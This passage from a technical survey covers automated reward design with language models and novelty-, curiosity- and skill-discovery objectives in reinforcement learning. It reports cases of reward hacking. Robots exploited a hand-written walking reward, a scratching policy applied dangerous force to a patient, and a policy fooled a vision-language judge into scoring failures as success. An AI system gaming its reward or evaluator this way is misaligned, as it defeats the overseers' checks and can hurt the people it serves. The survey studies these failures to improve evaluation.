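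The benchmarks measure success, but alignment is scored by a model similar to the one that guided the search. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss the same faults, RDA will look better aligned than it is. Lee and colleagues present alignment as their main contribution and note that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

By 2026 researchers had developed more than a dozen variations on this loop and tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 of these variations in a shared codebase, and compares six of them.

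| Method | How it searches | What it uses to rank rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from each round | Benchmark's own signal |
| REvolve | Keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines their members | Benchmark's own signal |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of past rewards, including ones that weren't the best | Benchmark's own signal |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers | Benchmark's own signal |
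| CARD | Writes one reward per round and checks it against stored attempts before training | Nothing |
| RDA | Revises the reward whose policy looks best on video | Vision-language model |

On one of the four sets of tasks, the "benchmark's own signal" was a test for success. On the other three, it was the return under the environment's hand-written reward. The language model was never given that reward, but the return under it still determined which of the new rewards were kept.

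The 21 tasks included ten with a robot arm from Meta-World, five standard ones such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, four from Assistax (where a robot arm helps a disabled person), and two from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and judged the videos for RDA. Every method trained 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained four.

REvolve did best on every set of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods was consistently better than another. CARD, which ran on only two of the four sets, did worse than the others, but the gap was smaller than one would expect from a tenfold difference in training. Each extra round of revision brought a smaller gain, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

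The revisions didn't bring the rewards closer to the hand-written ones either. The researchers checked this for four methods, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based terms. On Meta-World, the first round's best rewards were already fairly close to the hand-written ones, at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. Closeness had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed, which fits the earlier finding that a reward's success depends heavily on the learning setup.

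### Thirty design choices

The researchers then took 30 features from these methods and from their own ideas, and added each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- The program evaluates the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, as measured by the candidate reward itself, instead of the final version.
- The language model receives a summary of the results instead of the full details.
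- The program scores candidates by task success.
- The language model can refer to the last four turns of its conversation.

The other 26 features showed no clear benefit. They included advice on reward design, larger populations, the environment's source code and starting each policy from the best one so far. Some of these may help on particular tasks, since nine tasks are too few to detect small effects. Even if none of the 30 features had any effect, about one on average would appear helpful by chance when judged by 95% confidence intervals, so perhaps one of the four that seemed to help is a false positive.

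Next, the researchers tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA's success rate by 0.21. That configuration, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code. The program evaluates the version of each policy that earned the most reward. The judge gives a continuous score and receives simulator measurements as well as video. The program also keeps the current best reward until another beats it. A second method, ERA-S, differs only in that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own signal.

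To rank all eight methods, the researchers compared every run of each method with every run of the others on the same task and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the researchers left out every task used in development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U did this even though its searches never used the benchmark's signal. The researchers did, however, use success rates to choose the recipe.

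### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and uses the same scale as Kendall's.

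| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Standard tasks | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Meta-World, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open, the raters and the benchmark mostly agreed. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the environment's hand-written reference reward for walking or crawling, but the robots flailed as they moved, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

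To test whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers also programmed two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The reward for walking multiplies scores for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 m/s and low effort, but it has no term for taking steps, so a robot that hops along upright can score well on all three. The fault therefore lies in the hand-written reward, which automated search found ways to exploit.

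On Assistax, by contrast, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. Success there depends on contact and force, and the raters often couldn't tell from the camera's position whether the tool was touching the person. One policy for scratching an itch earned a high reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

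Two raters, both involved in the research, are too few to establish what people in general would think. They had only 24 clips in common, and their rankings of these correlated at 0.83 for completion and, on 17 clips, at 0.54 for naturalness. The low correlation on HumanoidBench also comes from only two tasks, and it is hard to rank policies when nearly all of them look bad. But few people would call backward hopping walking, and the force on the arm is a measurement, so neither finding depends on the raters' taste. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, the raters found only 11 very unnatural.

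### Checking the evaluator

A vision-language judge, which might catch what the benchmark misses, has weaknesses of its own. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings of the clips differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. These are the policies for which a search most needs the judge, because it has to choose between several good candidates. At one point, the model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves.

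The risk is greater when an agent trains directly on the judge's output than in RDA, where the judge only chooses among a few dozen trained policies. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot whose only reward was a vision-language model's judgement of whether it had finished the task. In a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never succeeded because it learned to produce situations that the model misclassified as success. The gripper in front of the camera had fooled human evaluators in a similar way nine years earlier.

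Automation therefore moves the problem to the evaluator, whether that is a person, a task metric or a vision-language model. This is often worthwhile, because a search that trains a policy on each candidate reward and evaluates the result catches many of the errors that experts in Booth and colleagues' study made by rating states one at a time. Evaluation is easy to get right for tasks like opening a drawer, but much harder when success depends on something the evaluator can't observe or nobody thought to specify. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving a judge the measurements it needs, such as velocity when the task is about speed. For the scratching arm, that would mean the force on the patient's skin, but a designer would have to realise beforehand that the robot might press too hard.

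## Can seeking novelty take the place of a task reward?

All these evaluators judge how well the agent is doing. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, instead rewarded behaviour only for differing from earlier behaviour.

Their method, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of neural networks, makes slightly altered copies of those with high scores and discards those with low ones. The score is normally the network's fitness, a measure of success at the task. Novelty search uses a different score, based on a behaviour descriptor: a list of numbers, chosen by a person, that summarises what a network did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it finished. The program also keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new behaviour is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours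 in the archive and the current population:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

In the maze, each d is a squared distance, and the score doesn't depend on where the goal is. With k = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. One that finishes 10, 20 and 30 units away scores about 467.

### A maze with dead ends

The fitness score in the maze is a constant minus the robot's final straight-line distance from the goal. The harder of two mazes has dead ends that run close to the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. A network that steers the robot into a dead end therefore scores well, and altered copies that start along the correct route leave the robot farther from the goal and die out. Under novelty search, a dead end scores poorly once several robots have finished there, and a corridor where none have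 finished scores higher. The population spreads through the maze until a robot reaches the goal. The program checks for this only to know when to stop.

In the second task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors detected whether each foot touched the ground. Its descriptor was the position of its centre of mass at each second.

| Test | Measure | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
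|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | Average attempts before a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Harder maze | Runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze without two outer walls | Runs that solved it | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking | Average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |
| Walking | Best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | not tested |

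A walker that learns to fall as far forward as possible gets stuck there instead of learning to walk. More than 40% of the runs that selected for fitness settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but once the population has found several, staying upright is one of the few new behaviors left to find.

The comparison somewhat favors novelty search, because straight-line distance is a poor fitness score for a maze. Distance along the corridors would have removed these dead ends, but the designer would have needed to know the route. Using the robot's final position as the descriptor also relies on the designer's knowledge, since the task is about where the robot ends up. When Lehman and Stanley used fitness as the descriptor, so that all robots equally far from the goal counted as the same, only 11 of 40 runs solved the harder maze. Other changes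 to the descriptor hurt performance less. A descriptor of 200 positions along the robot's path worked about as well as the final position, and one that distinguished only 16 squares took about three times as long.

The missing walls mattered most because a robot outside the maze can always find another empty spot, and it learns nothing about corridors by going there. In the closed maze, seeking novelty led the robot to the goal because there were few other new places to go.

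### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search produces a collection of behaviours but does not select for how well they perform. Quality-diversity methods add this selection by using a fitness score. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one such method, MAP-Elites. A person chooses a fitness score and a few features, then divides the features into ranges to form a grid. For robot designs, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. The program repeatedly copies a design from a random occupied cell, alters the copy and tests the altered copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

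The method keeps a slow design as long as no other robot of similar height and weight is faster, and that design may lead to a better one. The output is a map of the best design found for each cell, although some cells may stay empty. But the method still needs a score for success, and a flaw in that score can affect every cell.

Language models have since taken over parts of this process. In *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), they alter short programs for Core War, a game in which the programs fight inside a simulated computer. Four different models working together filled 80.6% of the grid's cells, compared with 63.0% for a single-node search with the same number of model calls. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) replaces the fixed grid with Dominated Novelty Search, a 2025 method that scores each candidate by its distance from better-performing ones.

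*QD-Rec* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether a new entry is novel enough to join an archive of recommendations. The archive kept growing, but its diversity, measured as the average distance between entries, hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. The model was probably admitting variations on what the archive already contained. A hand-chosen descriptor is restrictive, but it makes clear what counts as different.

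### Curiosity as prediction error

Evolution can wait until the end of an attempt to score it, whereas most reinforcement learning algorithms work best with a reward at every step. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, based one on surprise. It is a pseudo-reward, meaning that the method computes it for itself:

pseudo-reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

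Here φ(s′) is a list of features of the next observation, φ̂(s′) is a network's prediction of them from the current features and the action, and η sets the scale. The prediction improves in familiar places, so the pseudo-reward there shrinks and the policy shifts towards unfamiliar places.

The features determine what counts as surprising. If the network had to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would always count as surprising. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the features on a different task, predicting the agent's action from two successive observations. Leaves don't help with this task, so the features don't need to represent them. In a 3D maze with a reward at the goal, the researchers covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with these features still learned to reach the goal every time, while one that predicted pixels did much worse.

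In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It couldn't get past a pit 38% of the way through, because jumping across takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and failed jumps gave it no evidence that anything lay beyond.

Curiosity training produces a single policy, which can get worse as its pseudo-reward fades. The policy from the game's first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After further training there on curiosity alone, it covered 98. It couldn't get past a difficult point, and everything before it had become too predictable to produce much reward.

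### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because the end of an episode can reveal much about the task. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for an agent to learn to score highly.

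Agents scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned as in Pathak and colleagues' method, and in 70% when the features came from an untrained network with random weights. Beating a random agent is a low bar, but in some games these agents scored nearly as well as agents trained on the points. One agent, practising in 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* at once, reached 11 levels. Another controlled both sides in Pong, and its rallies grew longer until the game's emulator malfunctioned.

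Breakout shows why seeking novelty can work. Each brick the ball removes makes the pattern less familiar, and losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the network predicts well. The agent therefore finds the most novelty by staying alive and hitting bricks, which also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange for new sights to follow from good play. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, novelty did not go with good play, and the agents did worse than random ones. No designer ties novelty to usefulness in a robot's surroundings, so the Atari results are weak evidence about robots. The study did include Ant, which developed something like walking, but the researchers judged that from video.

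### The noisy television

Prediction error persists if the outcome is random. Suppose a feature will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent trains. The error for an ordinary corridor falls towards zero with training. An agent that maximises prediction error would therefore watch a television that changes channel at random rather than explore the corridor.

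*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. To address it, he proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, but researchers have found this hard to compute at scale.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal as well as the curiosity bonus. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The features that had ignored white noise did not prevent this, because the agent's own action changed the picture and the features had to encode that change to identify the action.

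In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the prediction problem with one that has no randomness in it:

pseudo-reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The network f has fixed random weights, and f̂ learns to copy its output for each observation x that the agent meets. The output of f is arbitrary but always the same for a given observation, so a large error mostly indicates that the agent has seen little like x before. People still choose the networks and the scaling of the observations.

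They tested this bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are hundreds of steps apart. PPO averaged 2,497 points without a bonus and 8,152 with the new bonus. An average human player scores 4,753. PPO averaged only 400 with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. That agent went back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent couldn't predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

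These agents also received the game's points. With the bonus alone, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. But seeking novelty didn't always lead to progress. Once agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull, perhaps because they had rarely experienced such danger. They also seldom saved keys for the last two doors, since saving them meant passing up easier doors and the immediate points for opening them.

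The new bonus makes the television less attractive to the agent, but it still attracts the agent somewhat because every screen of static is a new picture that f̂ has not been trained on. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that agents with this bonus still watched a noisy television, and that adding a memory of past surprises made them watch less. With the memory, they did slightly better than an agent with no bonus, and none of the other curiosity methods in that test did.

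### Spreading out over the states

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, set a target that doesn't change as the agent learns. The aim is to maximise the entropy of d(s), the share of its time that the agent spends in each state s. Entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. The algorithm estimates d for the policies it has so far, trains a new policy with a reward of roughly −ln d(s), adds it to the collection and repeats. If the agent has spent 90% of its time in one of two rooms, that room gives a reward of 0.11 per step and the other gives 2.30, so the next policy goes to the less visited room. The result is a mixture of policies, from which the agent draws one at random at the start of each episode. For environments with finitely many states, Hazan and colleagues proved that the mixture comes close to the highest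 possible entropy with a reasonable amount of computation.

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't work. In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) estimate the entropy from the gaps between visited states. Around each of N states, they draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. If the ball's volume is V, it holds about k of the N states, so the density there is about k / (N × V). Averaging −ln of this density over the states gives

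entropy ≈ average of ln(N × V / k) + a correction that depends only on k

Larger gaps between states give a higher entropy estimate. If two numbers describe each state, doubling every distance makes each ball four times as large and raises the estimate by ln 4, or about 1.39. Mutti and colleagues use this estimate to train a single policy that covers the state space by itself, over a number of steps that a person chooses. They assume that the environment has no dangerous states, which suits a simulator but not a real robot.

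*Behavior From the Void* (2021) turns the estimate into a pseudo-reward for each state. Apart from an exponent on the distances, it is

pseudo-reward = ln(c + mean distance to the k nearest neighbours)

where c is a constant. This is close to the novelty score of Lehman and Stanley, but it applies to single states instead of whole attempts, and a neural network supplies the features in which it measures distance. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) found that an untrained network with random weights can supply them. The choice of features still matters, because a robot that spreads out over joint angles may wriggle on the spot, while one that spreads out over positions has to travel.

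### New and within reach

Prediction error and state entropy are still common measures of novelty in continuous spaces, according to *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026). Recent work often uses them to prepare for a task reward or to supplement one. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the nearest-neighbour estimate to a more general kind of entropy and uses it to collect training data. *K-Myriad* (2026) uses parallel agents without a task reward to give later learning a better starting point. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the entropy bonus to a task reward to make policies more robust. It discounts the bonus more heavily when an episode continues after the task is complete, because the agent may otherwise explore too much.

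Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, correct a more basic fault. Suppose an agent starts each episode in one of two sealed rooms, and only rarely in the second. The second room will always look novel, but an agent in the first room wastes its time trying to get there. Their agent chooses a goal from the places it has already visited, scoring each one by

score = (expected value of γ^τ) / n

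where τ is the number of steps needed to reach the goal, γ is the discount factor and n counts earlier visits to places nearby. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away with five visits scores 0.90 / 5 = 0.18, and one 100 steps away with a single visit scores 0.37. A goal in the sealed room scores zero, because the agent never arrives. If the estimated chance of reaching the chosen goal drops along the way, the agent picks another.

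In two grid environments with unreachable areas, agents using this score chose unreachable goals about an eighth as often as agents using novelty alone. Across nearly all the test environments, coverage averaged over training was typically 0.86, where 1 means the whole space. The two closest earlier methods reached 0.79 and 0.74, and random actions reached 0.40. Training produces one policy that takes a goal as input, so a person can later send the agent to places it has learned to reach.

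A person still decides what counts as a place. Most of these tests defined it by two numbers, such as a position, and none used more than eight. The method also needs a radius within which two places count as the same. With camera images, nearly every observation is unique, so every count is about the same and novelty doesn't distinguish one goal from another. For such cases, Yang and colleagues suggest learned curiosity or the mutual information between skills and trajectories.

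## How can an agent learn many distinct skills with no task reward?

A reward for novelty gives an agent no reason to keep a behaviour once it has become familiar. To learn many skills, the agent needs an objective that keeps rewarding old behaviours while it adds new ones, such as the mutual information between skills and states. Each skill then earns reward for reaching states from which an observer could tell which skill is running, and it keeps earning reward as long as the other skills behave differently. The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018).

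### Empowerment and Variational Intrinsic Control

The idea grew out of empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. Take an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay put. From the open floor it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is ln 5, about 1.6. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three squares and an empowerment of ln 3, about 1.1. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves the corner. Once it has found a place with many options, it has no incentive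 to leave, and Salge and colleagues point out that the measure isn't designed for exploration. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) made it practical to estimate empowerment with neural networks. The measure is still in use, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies it to the influence a person has when a robot is also acting.

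Classical empowerment considers fixed sequences of actions, which work badly in a noisy environment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) instead uses skills that can respond to what happens as they run. In a grid of four rooms where random pushes moved the agent, an agent that committed to 25 actions in advance could reliably reach about 5 different states, while one that observed its position as it moved could reach about 46. VIC draws a skill, runs it to the end and has a second network predict the skill from the agent's start and end states. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is better. With 30 skills and a simple linear model, each skill came to reach a different part of a grid. With neural networks, the method failed unless the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy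 fixed. They also found that the agent tended to avoid unfamiliar places, because the second network had not yet learned to predict which skill led there.

DIAYN keeps the guessing network, now called the discriminator, but changes most of the rest of the method. The table is based on the comparison in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018).

| | VIC | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| What the discriminator sees | First and last states | Each state by itself |
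| When the reward arrives | At the end of the skill | At every step |
| How often each skill runs | Learned, or fixed in advance | Equally often |
| Bonus for random actions | No | Yes |

### Deriving the objective

Let Z be the skill, drawn at random, S a state the agent visits and A the action it takes there. DIAYN maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term is high when the states reveal the skill. The second is the entropy of the actions when all the skills are mixed together, so it favours varied actions across the mixture. The third penalises skills that differ only in their actions. For example, a robot arm can grip a cup lightly or firmly without moving it. Nobody watching could tell the difference, so Eysenbach and colleagues didn't want the two grips to count as separate skills.

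The first term is H(Z) − H(Z | S), as in the example with two rooms, and the third expands in the same way:

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)

The two copies of H(A | S) cancel, which leaves

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is largest when all skills are equally likely, so DIAYN fixes the distribution over skills to be uniform. Training should reduce H(Z | S), the observer's remaining uncertainty about which skill is running once it sees the state. H(A | S, Z) is the randomness of each skill's actions, which SAC already maximises. In practice, DIAYN weights this term by α = 0.1.

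The last two terms conflict. A skill that acts at random wanders, so it stays recognisable only if it wanders in a region the other skills avoid. Eysenbach and colleagues tried several values of the weight α on a point moving in a box. With a small α, the skills moved in different directions but each explored little. A larger α made each skill cover more of the box, and a still larger one made the skills hard to tell apart.

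One obstacle remains. H(Z | S) depends on p(z | s), the true probability that skill z is running given state s, and calculating that would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's guess, q(z | s). Then

−H(Z | S) = average of ln p(z | s) ≥ average of ln q(z | s)

The inequality holds because no guessed probabilities can have a higher average logarithm than the true probabilities. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from q to p, which is never negative.

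In the two-room example, where each skill spent 90% of its time in its own room, the mutual information was about 0.37. Suppose the discriminator gives the likelier skill a probability of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9. The average of ln q is then 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.36, and adding H(Z) = 0.69 gives an estimate of 0.33. The discriminator's errors can only make the skills look less distinguishable than they are, at least when the average covers enough data. This is an advantage over a reward model trained on human comparisons, whose errors can make a bad policy look good.

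### The training loop

The pseudo-reward follows from the bound:

pseudo-reward = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z, or 1/50 if there are 50 skills. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The program draws a skill and keeps it for the whole episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps.
2. At each step, the policy network reads the state and the skill's code z and draws an action.
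3. The discriminator reads the new state and gives each of the 50 skills a probability.
4. The agent receives the pseudo-reward, which depends on the probability given to the skill that is actually running.
5. SAC adjusts the policy to earn more, and the discriminator learns from the correct answer.

| Probability given to the right skill | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | ln 50 = 3.9 |
| 0.5 | ln 25 = 3.2 |
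| 0.04 | ln 2 = 0.7 |
| 0.02 (chance) | ln 1 = 0 |
| 0.001 | ln 0.05 = −3.0 |

At first, all the skills behave almost alike, and the discriminator does no better than chance. But the policy network takes the code z as an input, so the skills differ slightly from the start. If skill 7 leans forward slightly more than the rest, the discriminator may come to assign it a probability of 0.04 in such states. Skill 7 then earns a reward of 0.7 for leaning forward, so it leans further, and the discriminator assigns it a higher probability. The policy and the discriminator both gain when these predictions improve, so Eysenbach and colleagues describe the process as a cooperative game, which avoids many of the instabilities of training two networks against each other.

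Skill learning can fail to get started when something else hides the small initial differences between skills. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which uses DIAYN as a baseline, the agent and the objects around it began each episode in random positions. The paper reports that adding a fixed bias to each skill's choice of action was important for getting distinguishable skills, because it made the skills differ noticeably from the start.

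The table also shows that raising the discriminator's probability for the correct skill from chance to 0.5 adds 3.2 to the reward per step, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.7. A skill that the discriminator already recognises therefore gains little reward from becoming more distinctive, which is one reason such skills often cover only a small part of the state space.

### Why the constant matters

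When all 50 skills are equally likely, −ln p(z) equals ln 50 at every step, whatever the agent does, so it seems the term could be left out. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), a more recent method for robots, states that the term is needed only if the skills are not equally likely.

That is right for HalfCheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so that the constant adds the same amount to every return. It is wrong for Hopper, whose episode ends when it falls. Without the constant, the pseudo-reward is ln q, the logarithm of a probability, and can never be above zero. Suppose the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.5 throughout, and ignore discounting:

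| | Falls after 20 steps | Stays up for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ln q alone | −14 | −693 |
| ln q − ln p(z) | 64 | 3,219 |

If the reward is ln q alone, each further step lowers the total reward, so the best policy is to end the episode by falling over at once. Adding the constant makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent can collect more reward by staying upright.

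Eysenbach and colleagues give a second justification. If the episode continued after the fall, with the robot in a state where the skills were indistinguishable, the discriminator would perform at chance and the pseudo-reward would be zero, the same as after an episode ends.

The constant therefore acts as a bonus of up to 3.9 per step for staying alive, not far below the 5 per step that the standard humanoid earns for staying upright. Because Hopper's designers chose to end the episode when it falls, DIAYN rewards it for balancing even without a task reward.

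### Two skills on a grid

In very simple environments, one can work out the best set of skills exactly. One example is an N by N grid, with N even, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and stays in place if it runs into a wall. The agent has two skills, and the episodes are long enough that the starting position doesn't matter.

No pair of skills can beat a certain score. H(Z) is ln 2, H(Z | S) can't fall below zero, and the entropy of a choice among four moves can't exceed ln 4. The objective is therefore at most

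ln 2 + α ln 4

If one skill stays in the top half of the grid and the other stays in the bottom half, the square always identifies the skill, so H(Z | S) = 0. When α is zero, the two skills reach the maximum of ln 2, which completes the proof.

With α above zero, each skill should also act as randomly as it can. Away from the border between the halves, it can choose each of the four moves with probability 1/4. In the row next to the border, it must not cross the border, but it can move left with probability 3/8, right with 3/8 and back into its own half with 1/4. The chance of moving from any square to a neighbouring one in the same half then equals the chance of moving back, so the skill spends equal time in every square of its half. The action entropy in the border row is 1.08 instead of ln 4 = 1.39. That row makes up 2/N of each half, so the total loss is about 0.61 × α / N, which shrinks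 as the grid grows. On an 8-by-8 grid with α = 0.1, the pair scores 0.824, and the upper limit is 0.832.

Eysenbach and colleagues say in their main text that an even split is the unique optimum, but their proof shows only that it is an optimum. With α = 0, two skills that push into opposite corners and never move also score ln 2. The bonus for random actions separates the two cases. In a corner, two of the four moves keep the agent in place, so its actions can have an entropy of ln 2, and the pair of corner skills scores 0.762 with α = 0.1. A pair of skills that each roam over half the grid scores only 0.06 higher.

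An agent with perfectly distinguishable skills can also remain ignorant of its surroundings. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a world with an unknown fact, either 0 or 1. From the start, the agent can read the fact, which takes it to one of two rooms depending on the answer, or go straight to one of two other rooms. It stays wherever it arrives. With two skills, DIAYN's objective is at its maximum only when the skills never end up in the same room. Reading always leads to the same room in any given world, so at most one skill can read, and the agent learns the fact in at most half of its runs. It can also reach the maximum without ever reading. The theorem concerns the exact maximum of the objective, not what a neural network would learn.

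### Why every skill gets equal practice

VIC can learn how often to run each skill. That sounds sensible, since H(Z) − H(Z | S) can be increased by running the recognisable skills more often. For a given discriminator, the best choice is to run each skill in proportion to

exp(average of ln q(z | s) over the states that skill z visits)

Suppose the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 0.9 for 25 of the skills and 0.1 for the other 25. The first group then runs nine times as often as the second. Those skills get more practice and the discriminator trains on more examples of them, which probably increases the imbalance at the next update. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have.

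"Diversity Is All You Need" measures how evenly an agent uses its skills by the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when all 50 run equally often. In the example, it drops to about 35 after one update. On HalfCheetah, learning the distribution over skills reduced the effective number by a factor of ten, and it did the same on two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley. With a fixed distribution, the effective number can't fall, and the agent keeps practising skills that couldn't be recognised earlier in training.

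The comparison isolates the effect of learning the distribution, because the version that did so was otherwise identical to DIAYN. It is weaker evidence about VIC as published, since Gregor and colleagues also allowed for a fixed distribution and used one in their 30-skill grid. Practising some skills more than others isn't always harmful. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) favours skills that are becoming easier to recognise over those that already are easy to recognise, and reports that its agent learned distinguishable skills faster and without the collapse.

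### What the simulated robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested DIAYN on a point that started at the centre of a box, and six skills spread out in six directions. In a second test, the point started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN by default discourages two skills from visiting the same state. All the skills still went down the hallway together and separated in the room, because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards and the room had space for every skill to be recognisable.

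On the pole-balancing task, none of the 50 skills balanced the pole at first, but about half did by the end of training. They balanced it at different positions along the track, some holding still and others swinging back and forth. On another task, where a car has to get out of a valley, several skills succeeded, some by reversing first to gain speed and others by setting off forwards.

The next experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, tiptoe and scoot along on its nose. Hopper learned to hop in both directions, hop on the spot, balance and dive. Ant learned to jump, turn in place, flip onto its back and walk along many different curves. Most of HalfCheetah's skills involved continual motion rather than a fixed pose, probably because its observation includes its speed. A discriminator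 can therefore tell a fast runner from a slow one from a single observation.

The researchers evaluated every skill on the standard task reward, which the agent had never received during training.

| Robot | Typical score when trained on the task reward | Scores of DIAYN's skills |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 to 5,000 | Large for fast forward running; about −100 for flips, nose-flops and running in place; far lower for running backwards |
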